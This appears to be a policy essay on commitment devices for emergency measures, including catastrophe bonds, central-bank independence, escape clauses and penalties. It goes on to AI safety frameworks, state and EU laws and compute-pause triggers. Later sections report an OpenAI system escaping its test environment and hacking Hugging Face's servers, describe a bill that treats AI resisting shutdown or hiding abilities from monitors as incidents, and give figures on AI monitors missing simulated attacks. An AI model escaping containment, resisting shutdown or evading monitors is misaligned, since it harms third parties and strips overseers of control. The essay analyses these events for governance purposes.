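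Whether an automatic measure holds also depends on its size. The 2013 cuts reduced most Medicare payments, including those to doctors, by 2 percent. Congress suspended that reduction during the pandemic but otherwise left it in force. It never allowed the far larger cuts that the fee formula would have made. An automatic start can make a moderate C politically bearable, but a large enough C will unite even opponents against the measure.

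### Insurance that pays on a measured trigger

Jamaica has used a contract to take the decision away from politicians. In 2024 investors bought a $150 million catastrophe bond that the World Bank issued on Jamaica's behalf. They would earn interest, but would lose their money to Jamaica if a severe hurricane struck. Because air pressure falls as a hurricane gets stronger, the bond used the storm's pressure in set areas around the island as its trigger, so no one had to add up the damage first.

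When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid out in full. Jamaica's chief fiscal economist explained in *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration* (Evans, 2026) that the money helped restore electricity. It was a small share of what the country needed, since the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at about $8.8 billion. The investors had good reason to regret their promise, but they could not go back on it because the World Bank already held their money.

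Such a contract changes C in the inequality. Jamaica and its donors paid the premium in calm years, so the measure no longer cost the government anything when the hurricane came. The commitment lasts only while somebody keeps renewing the contract, and a government that has seen no storms for a decade may resent paying the premium.

Clarke and Wren-Lewis (2016), in *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance*, work out when a contract of this kind is worth its price. In their model, several benefactors, such as governments or donors, care about a person who has an income y and may lose L in a disaster. The person can buy protection beforehand. Each benefactor j wants to maximise the expected value of

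δ × u(x) − aⱼ

where x is what the person has left to live on, u(x) is how well off that makes them, aⱼ is the benefactor's aid, and δ is how much the benefactor cares. Another dollar helps a poor person more than a comfortable one. So after a disaster the benefactors give until the person reaches a certain level of x, and then stop. Their aid puts a floor under the person's living standard.

This floor produces the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose people earn 100 and have a one-in-ten chance each year of losing 80. Fair insurance costs 8 and leaves them with 92 either way. If donors will bring any victim up to 50, someone without insurance has 100 in nine years out of ten and 50 in the other. Under a common model of attitudes to risk, in which utility is the logarithm of the money a person ends up with, people skip the insurance whenever the floor is above about 43. At a floor of 50, donors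 pay 30 after each loss, and victims end up with 50 instead of the 92 they would have had with insurance. At a floor of 30, people buy the insurance. The problem therefore arises with moderately generous donors, because stingy ones leave people with a reason to insure and extremely generous ones would have wanted to pay for everything anyway.

When aid is misallocated, donors give less, and people who can't count on help protect themselves in wasteful ways, such as planting a mixture of crops that yields less. Suppose the agency that reports losses misses a fifth of the real ones and invents losses for a tenth of the people who had none. If one person in ten has a loss, only 8 of every 17 reported losses are real. Before a disaster, donors would gladly pay for honest reporting. Afterward, honest reporting is worth less to them because people have already taken their precautions, so a promise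 to audit the agency later is hard to believe.

The remaining problem is that donors may delay in case others pay, even though late aid costs more. Clarke and Wren-Lewis cite an estimate that an early response to an extreme drought is about three times as cost-effective as a late one. For example, help might cost 30 now or 90 later, with donors splitting the later cost equally. Either of two donors would do better to pay the 30 now than to wait and pay 45. But if there are five donors, they all wait, because each would then pay only 18.

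Contracts with a third party ease these problems in different ways.

- Against the Samaritan's dilemma, donors can buy or subsidise insurance for the people at risk, who are then already covered when disaster strikes, so the donors feel less need to add more. The subsidy has to leave people paying for any extra risk. India capped what farmers pay for crop insurance, which gives them no reason to reduce risks beyond the cap.
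- Against misallocation, a government can tie its own relief to the same trigger as a private insurer's payments. An official who invents losses then costs the insurer money, and the insurer will object. After India brought private insurers into its crop scheme in 2010, the scheme invested much more in accurate data on harvests.
- Against delay, donors can agree in advance who pays which part of a premium. They may take years over that without leaving anyone hungry in the meantime.

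In the model, ordinary emergency funds also lead people to protect themselves less, because they know that a donor with a large reserve or an easy line of credit can cheaply give more. Insurance that pays only in proportion to the disaster avoids this problem because it covers the promised relief without leaving cash for anything further.

Mexico's disaster fund provides some evidence of how thresholds work in practice. The Financial Protection Forum's *Increasing Commitment Through Disaster Risk Finance* summarises Laura Boudreau's work on the fund, which approved almost every request in its early years. The fund later refused many more requests, particularly where measured thresholds decided which towns qualified. Requests and approvals still rose in presidential election years, so the thresholds reduced political influence without removing it. Nobody knows how officials would have behaved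 without the fund. In 2020 Mexico's Congress voted to abolish the trust that held its money.

A trigger can also fail to go off in a real disaster. For the 2015–16 season, Malawi paid about $4.7 million for drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The agency used a computer model to estimate from rainfall how many people a drought would harm, and the estimate was too low to trigger a payout. More than six million people needed food aid. The estimate was based on a slow-maturing maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster variety that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and paid about $8.1 million, which arrived in January 2017, nine months after the government had declared an emergency. Malawi was lucky that the agency chose to review the model, because it would have received nothing under the original one.

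Clarke and Wren-Lewis call the chance of such a mismatch basis risk. With a rainfall index, nobody can raise their payout by taking fewer precautions. But an index that is wrong too often wastes aid as badly as a dishonest agency would, and above some level of error donors do better to measure actual losses instead.

### False alarms, gaming and surprises

A measure that starts automatically can start when a person would have seen no reason to use it. On 14 September 2026, South Korea's stock exchange opened an evening session, and a safeguard that pauses trading in a single share for two minutes went off 1,637 times, about four times as often as during that day's regular session. But prices were calmer overall in the evening, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*. So few people were trading that small orders could move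 a share's price a long way. The exchange had set the safeguard to detect panic, but thin trading caused most of the evening's pauses.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a real emergency comes once in ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, and a trigger goes off wrongly once every 500 days. Five of every six alarms will then be false. Hardly anyone will mind if each one stops trading for 15 minutes. But if each closed the shops for a month, people would lose five months in a decade for nothing, and they would probably get rid of the rule before the real emergency arrived. An automatic measure can therefore have a sensitive trigger only if it does little harm and ends soon.

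Frequent use may weaken support even for short halts. In October 2026, Korea stopped trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8 percent, the ninth such halt of the year (The Korea Times, *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes*, 2026). Korea also suspends computerised orders for five minutes after smaller moves, and had done so 42 times by late July. Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argued that the orders pile up during the pause and then flood the market, and called on the country to reconsider the measure. The editorial did not test this claim, but complaints of this sort ended China's rule.

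People who cannot stop an automatic measure may try to keep it from applying to them. The 2011 budget law also capped yearly spending but exempted wars, so Congress and successive presidents paid for some ordinary military activities out of the war budget. The caps stayed in the law but limited spending less than they appeared to. Satellite or seismometer readings are much harder to manipulate than figures that officials compile, which is a good reason to prefer them as triggers even when they track the damage less closely.

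Exact thresholds also lead to very different outcomes for nearly identical events. In July 2026 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off southern Mexico nearly triggered the country's catastrophe bond (Evans, 2026, *Near-miss for Mexico's parametric catastrophe bond on Friday's M7.3 earthquake*). A payout that rises in steps reduces these differences, but it gives the parties more numbers to negotiate.

The hardest cases are those nobody imagined when writing the rule. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes, while some shares briefly traded for a cent. The American circuit breaker did not halt trading, because its lowest trigger was 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, since the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The exchanges had designed the rule for a long day of selling like the one in 1987,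 not for a few minutes of malfunction. Only after the crash, they lowered the triggers, extended the hours in which those triggers could halt trading, and added separate limits for single shares.

For this reason the Financial Protection Forum recommends keeping some discretionary backup for when the rules fail. Malawi needed such a backup. But anyone who can correct a faulty trigger can also switch off a working one, and will hear the strongest arguments for doing so when the measure is most expensive.

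## Independent decision-makers, penalties and escape clauses

A government that doesn't trust itself to keep an emergency measure in place can give someone else the power to change or stop it. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that a government may even do well to choose a central banker who disagrees with it and puts "too large" a weight on keeping inflation down.

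The inflation example from the second section shows why. The government there chose 4 percent inflation, which everyone expected, and society suffered 8 in damage with no benefit. A banker who weighs the damage five times as heavily as the government does would choose 0.8 percent.

Such a banker also does less to help when something goes wrong. Suppose the value of a point of surprise inflation now varies from year to year, where before it was always 4. It is worth 2 in half of all years and 6 in the other half, when a jump in the oil price is putting people out of work. People must form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be.

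| Who sets inflation | Ordinary year | Bad year | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2% | 6% | −6 |
| A banker who counts the damage five times | 0.4% | 1.2% | +0.4 |
| A banker who never allows any inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A banker with the government's priorities and a target 4 points lower | −2% | 2% | +2 |

In this simplified version, the best weight for the banker is 1 + m²/v, where m is the average value of a surprise and v is its variance. Both are 4 here, so the weight is 1 + 16/4 = 5. The banker should be less extreme when the years differ more. In Rogoff's fuller model, the ideal weight is also large but finite.

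The last row of the table shows Lars Svensson's improvement on Rogoff. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, he showed that a lower inflation target can do better than a central banker with unusual priorities, at least when unemployment in one year doesn't carry over into the next. The lower target takes the same amount off each year's inflation, so the banker still responds fully to a bad year.

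The promiser who gave a harm of 40 a weight of 0.2 would not accept a cost of 10 to avert it, but anyone who gave it a weight of at least 0.25 would. On the occasions when the measure costs 60, it is no longer worth taking, but a decider with a weight above 1.5 would order it anyway. A government choosing someone to run an emergency measure therefore needs a person with roughly normal concern for the victims, rather than extreme concern, and no election to win.

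### Central banks and military bases

Most of the evidence on independence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared data from 16 industrial countries for 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse on average, so the study did not find the loss of flexibility that worried Rogoff.

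The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence caused low inflation, because countries where powerful groups, especially banks, dislike inflation tend to set up independent central banks and might have had low inflation without them. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that a central bank's legal independence predicted little about inflation in poorer countries, and that how often governments replaced its governor was a much better predictor.

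The American base-closure commission more closely resembles an emergency measure, because it imposed large, visible losses on particular places. By the 1980s many members of Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but nearly all of them defended the bases in their own districts or states. After Congress made closures harder in 1977, the Defense Department closed no major base for about a decade.

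Congress then gave up its power to choose which bases to close. Under the rules in force from 1991, the defense secretary proposed a list, and an independent commission held hearings and changed it. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days, and the president could veto that resolution. Congress did not stop any of the five lists between 1988 and 2005. The first four closed 97 major bases.

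Voting on the whole list at once changed who was in the majority. Suppose a list closes 30 bases, each closure costs its district 10, and each of the 435 districts gains 1 from the savings. If Congress voted on one base at a time, the 30 affected members could promise to protect one another's bases and recruit others who feared being next. If Congress voted on the whole list, 30 districts would lose and 405 would gain. Members could also campaign against a closure, confident that their vote would not stop it. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list.

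This shows that such a commission can get a decision carried out, but the decision may still be a poor one. Congress's auditors later reported that the 2005 round had cost about $35 billion to carry out, compared with an estimate of $21 billion, and that the expected savings over twenty years had fallen from about $36 billion to $10 billion.

### How governments take decisions back

An independent body is only as independent as the government allows. The political economist Susanne Lohmann remarked that Rogoff's side of the debate in effect treats the political damage from overriding a central bank as infinite, while Posen's side treats it as zero. She thinks the damage depends on whether anyone notices and cares enough to object.

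Turkey's president was willing to accept the consequences of removing an independent decision-maker. In March 2021 he dismissed the central bank's governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised interest rates by 2 percentage points. Ağbal had been in office for less than five months. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

Governments can also disable an independent body without formally abolishing it. The United States refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed even though the law that created it remained in force. The base-closure commission existed only when Congress authorised a round of closures, and during the 2010s Congress repeatedly rejected the Defense Department's requests for another.

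Capture is harder to see, because the body keeps working. The US Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore drilling and also policed its safety, so it had a reason to keep the oil flowing. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. With AI, the first difficulty is that few people know enough to judge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's AI law, records that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the state office that receives the companies' reports. A regulator and the companies will therefore often hire from the same small group of people, though none of this suggests that any of these contributors is biased.

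### Deposits, hostages and liability

An alternative to replacing the decision-maker is to raise the penalty for reneging, P. The simplest way is to require a deposit that is forfeited if the promise is broken. The expected penalty is the size of the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. The promiser who could avert only 30 percent of the harm needed a penalty of 4 before it would act. A deposit of 5 would be enough if forfeiture were certain, but not if the chance were 60 percent, because the expected penalty would then be only 3.

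Deposits work on people who agree to make them, but few people agree. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. About 11 percent accepted. Smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, a large effect given how many declined.

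Who holds the money also matters. Since 1977 American coal companies have had to post a bond before mining, to pay for restoring the land if they don't. Some states let large companies replace the bond with a promise backed by their own finances. Three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding.

Collateral doesn't have to be cash. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson compared it to the hostages that rulers once exchanged to guarantee treaties. One of his examples was oil companies that supply each other's customers in different regions, so each can retaliate if the other stops delivering. A good hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it but little to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to invent a breach and keep it. Hostages also raise P, as long as the holder would carry out the threat.

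Liability makes the promiser pay for the harm if it happens. This also belongs in P, and it doesn't require anyone to have declared a threshold crossed beforehand. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the harm is 40, the company is worth 10, and victims have an even chance of proving who caused it. P is then 5, however large the damages. That would still change the decision of the promiser with a weight of 0.2, since 8 + 5 is more than the cost of 10. If the chance of proof were one in ten, P would be 1 and the promiser would renege, since 8 + 1 is less than 10.

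Damages also come years later, so a leader with a strong present bias gives them little weight and may have left by the time they are due. Compulsory insurance partly solves this because the insurer charges for the risk now. American nuclear operators have to carry it and also contribute to a shared pool if one of them has a serious accident. To price AI risk, an insurer would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and I doubt its premium would be much better than a guess.

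### Promises made in public

A leader can also stake their reputation on a promise by making it publicly. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who publicly threaten another country and then back down lose support at home. He called this loss an audience cost. It raises R, and it makes the threat more believable because a leader who was bluffing would be less willing to risk it.

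In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz tested whether the public penalises a leader for making an empty threat. More than a thousand American adults read about one country invading another. Some read that the president stayed out of it, and others that he threatened to use force but didn't follow through. The outcome for the invaded country was the same in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

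Later experiments suggested that the effect was more conditional. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that presidents lose much less support when they explain that new information changed their decision. Voters are reasonable to respond this way, since new information is what distinguishes revising a commitment from breaking it, but this also gives every leader an obvious excuse. Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about trade agreements and found that a broken promise mattered mostly to people without strong views on trade. Those with strong views mostly judged the policy itself.

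Historians and others who study real crises have been more sceptical about audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they cannot back down, and that the public cares more about the result than about whether leaders do what they threatened. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

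President Obama's warning to Syria illustrates the sceptics' point. In 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons a red line. After a large chemical attack in August 2013, a Pew poll found that 48 percent of Americans opposed air strikes and 29 percent supported them. He asked Congress for approval, then accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons. Critics attacked his credibility for years, but in September 2013 more of the voters who were supposed to punish him for backing down opposed the strikes than supported them.

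Audience costs are probably real but fairly small. The experiments present people with a clear promise and a clear breach, but leaders take care to avoid being that clear, so the experiments probably overstate the costs. R is also weakest for the measures that need it most, because a public that dislikes the burden of a measure will forgive the leader who drops it.

### A price for leaving

Raising P and R may make people refuse to sign. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that the cost of reneging is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. A very heavy penalty can also force someone to keep a promise that has become foolish.

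In 1992 Lohmann proposed a compromise in which a government appoints Rogoff's strict banker but can overrule the bank if it accepts a fixed penalty, k. In ordinary years the penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling. In an extreme year it wouldn't, and the banker, who knows this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government gets most of the low inflation and some flexibility in extreme years.

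The same idea works for an emergency measure. Suppose the promiser can completely avert a harm of 40 (s = 1) and gives that harm a weight of 0.2. The measure usually costs 10 but in rare cases costs 60. Because it averts a harm of 40, it is worth taking at 10 but not at 60. The promiser keeps its word if 0.2 × 40 + k, or 8 + k, is at least the cost.

| Price k | 8 + k | When the measure costs 10 | When the measure costs 60 |
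|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| 5 | 13 | Keeps it | Suspends it, rightly |
| 32 | 40 | Keeps it | Suspends it, rightly |
| 55 | 63 | Keeps it | Keeps it, and society loses 20 |

If k is below 2, the penalty is too low to make the promiser act even in the usual case. If k is above 52, the promiser carries out the measure even when it does more harm than good. Any value in between leads to the right decision in both cases, which is encouraging because nobody could set k exactly.

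A price of 5 is still too low if costs can take other values. At a cost of 20, the measure is clearly worth taking, but this promiser would suspend it. A price of 32 leads to the right decision at every cost, because it equals the part of the harm that the promiser ignores (40 − 8). So the less a promiser cares about the victims, the more it should have to pay to suspend the measure.

An escape clause can also bring about its own use. With k at 5, the promiser holds out up to a cost of 13. If others expect it to give in and act on that expectation, they may push the cost from 10 to 15, and the promiser then gives in. Something like this happened in September 1992 to Britain, which had tied the pound to other European currencies under a system that allowed changes in the rates. Traders who expected a devaluation sold pounds. On a single day, the government raised interest rates from 10 to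 12 percent to defend the exchange rate, announced a further rise to 15 percent, and left the system that evening.

Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing has an escape clause with more visible conditions. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency beyond the state's control, but a majority of all its members must agree and adopt a plan for repaying the money. The government suspended the limit during the pandemic and later moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court cancelled the transfer, partly because the government had not shown how the spending related to the emergency. The conditions held because the court was willing to enforce them. In 2025 parliament loosened the limit itself by the required two-thirds majority, mainly for defence and infrastructure.

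By comparison, the clauses about rivals in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have carried almost no penalty. With k close to zero, the companies had little reason to keep those promises beyond their own concern about the harm.

### What the AI laws require

Several laws now penalize developers for breaking these frameworks, and California's was the first. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and took in over $500 million the year before. They must publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its framework, or misleads people about its compliance, can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a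 breach, which makes it more likely that someone will find out.

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a promise in its framework to halt, but would let the developer remove that promise. The developer would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It wouldn't need anyone's consent or have to give advance notice, and the law sets no minimum commitments for a framework.

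Fining companies for breaking their commitments also encourages vague wording, since a company that writes only that it "may" halt can carry on without risking a fine. Companies are likely to show the same reluctance to commit that Cukierman and colleagues saw in exchange-rate policy, and lawyers will probably advise them to promise less.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives large developers the same duty to comply with their own frameworks and the same 30 days to justify a change. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue over a breach. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the weaker version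 in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law does have one good safeguard against underfunding, since developers must pay the running costs of the office that administers it.

Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits of whether a company follows its framework. The audits start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

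The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. When it updates its framework, it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains why it made the changes. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. But the AI Act requires all developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they signed, so a company cannot avoid that duty by rewriting its framework. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

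| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the framework | A violation | A violation | Evidence that the developer may be breaching the AI Act |
| Rewriting it | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | The same | Send it to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
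| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

### Fines against the cost of a pause

The smallest company that California's framework rules cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals less than 18 hours of its revenue. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

A company could keep selling its existing models while it paused development, so comparing the fine with the cost of a pause requires a guess at how much revenue it would lose. Suppose that a six-month halt delays the next model and costs the company with $20 billion in annual revenue a tenth of that, or $2 billion. The California fine is then one two-thousandth of the loss. A prosecutor might count many violations, but the number needed to make the fines matter is implausible.

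The top European fine would be $600 million, which is a P of 3 on the scale of the earlier examples, where acting costs 10. This would be narrowly enough to make the promiser that gives the harm a weight of 0.2 and can avert all of it act, since 8 + 3 exceeds 10. The promiser that can avert only 30 percent would still not act, because 6 + 3 falls just short of 10. This assumes the company is certain to pay the maximum. If it sees only an even chance of paying, P falls to 1.5 and neither promiser acts.

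A defender of SB 53 could answer that it was not meant to force a pause. Singer and colleagues describe its purpose as producing evidence about AI risks so that later laws can be better, and they warn that acting too early can lock in bad rules. That is a fair defence, but it means that anyone who wants a pause to hold will have to look for a penalty outside SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older laws against OpenAI. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The grounds were public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to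 CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits could far exceed SB 53's fines. He also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, a broken promise that would once have damaged only a company's reputation could also cost it money, which moves part of R into P. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The case has only begun, and a court will take a long time to decide what, if anything, OpenAI owes.

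Even with larger fines, a company could withdraw its promise before breaking it. To prevent that, someone other than the company has to decide what a framework must contain. A bill sent to a New York State Senate committee in 2026 would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. A developer could still weaken its promises, but not below the state's minimum.

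## How a compute pause would be ordered, carried out and checked

A state that set minimum standards for AI frameworks could include a duty to pause. It would then have to define the same five parts as Germany's emergency brake, from the trigger to the ending condition. A pause within one country is the simplest case, because the government's inspectors can enter the data centres and its courts can enforce the order.

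### Why governments would target computing

Training methods are easy to share by email, but training a leading model also takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note that production of these chips depends on a few dozen highly advanced factories. The data centres that house the chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

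In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" for large training runs. One of them works for the campaign group PauseAI. The system would combine hardware that limits what chips can do, records that follow each chip from the factory to its user, and legal measures such as licences and export controls. They compare it to income tax, where legislators define what is taxable, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors look for cheats afterward. A pause would likewise need a defined limit, controls that block a forbidden run before it starts, and audits to find any that got through. They prefer a limit on computing to tests for dangerous abilities, because a test can find only the dangers somebody thought to look for.

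But the amount of computing power is a worse guide to danger than it used to be. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are close together on a measure of initial training, according to OpenAI's figures. Most of the progress between them came from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on how well it did. The chips spend much of that time generating attempts, which looks a lot like answering customers.

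Developers can also split a training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. All these methods still need chips, so computing power remains the best target for controls, even though the total used in training is a poor measure of what a model can do.

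### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Hard to dispute? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | Yes, if inspectors know the chips and hours | Use more efficient methods, or split a run into parts |
| Capability test | Partly | Choose easier tests, or a measure that misses later training |
| Incident | Usually, once the harm is public | Describe it as a test, or not look for it |
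| Speed-up of AI research | No | Withhold data, or choose a favourable measure |

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives a total number of operations that both sides can check. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second needs only about 28 hours to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

A fixed limit on total computing goes out of date as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which has not become law, covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing gets cheaper, that limit allows more of it, even though efficiency gains are a reason to allow less. Officials would have to correct the limit in the yearly update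 that the bill requires.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This would capture efficiency gains that a compute total misses. But Mowshowitz objects that perplexity covers only initial training, and that scores depend on each developer's data and on how its software divides text into pieces. A regulator could more easily use perplexity to track one company's progress than to apply the same limit to every company.

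An incident is easier for the public to understand, but some of the harm has usually happened by then. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident could be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, or an AI system resisting a lawful shutdown or hiding its abilities from a monitor. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". But Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The government could argue that the system had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. OpenAI could answer that the attack still happened during "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

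Alarms from a company's own monitors are far too common to trigger a national halt. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is over 21,000 blocks. Monitors also miss attacks. In an earlier test, Anthropic's monitoring caught only eight of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

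The most worrying sign may be AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors, and it is also the easiest to dispute. METR's estimate of the speedup is 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were a doubling of the pace, the best estimate would fall just short and the top of the range would be well above it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, so a company could defend itself by citing the fourth.

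Surveys of staff are no better. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to judge their own speed-up.

People already dispute whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic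 also removed some of METR's evidence from the public version, because it was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The second reason is serious, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders unable to check whether the threshold has been crossed.

A workable law would probably cover companies based on their total computing and trigger a short pause after a serious incident. A speed-up could also trigger a pause, but only if the law fixed the measure in advance, gave an outside assessor full access to the data, and specified whether the low or high end of the estimated range counts.

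### Who could order a halt

No US federal law expressly allows officials to stop a training run. A president could try to stretch the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make developers report large runs. The company would sue, and could cite a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would provide some of that authority. After an incident, the homeland security secretary could consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and then order a company to act. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the order would stay in force.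 But the bill says only that the secretary "may" issue an order, so if the secretary did nothing after an incident, the company could carry on, just as military aid to Egypt continued when officials stayed silent.

The bill is also poorly suited to a compute pause. Its non-exhaustive list of actions includes cutting off users and shutting a system down, but not stopping a training run. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million from a technology they offer to others. A developer could argue that this definition excludes unreleased models, to which METR attributed much of the speed-up at Anthropic.

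The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development as soon as it became law, without waiting for a sign of danger. Developers would later need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

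The bill would also permanently ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill, points out that the bill's sponsors had said current models can automate research. If so, companies would have to withdraw products already in use, which would make C very large.

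Neither bill is likely to pass. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Casar wants the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

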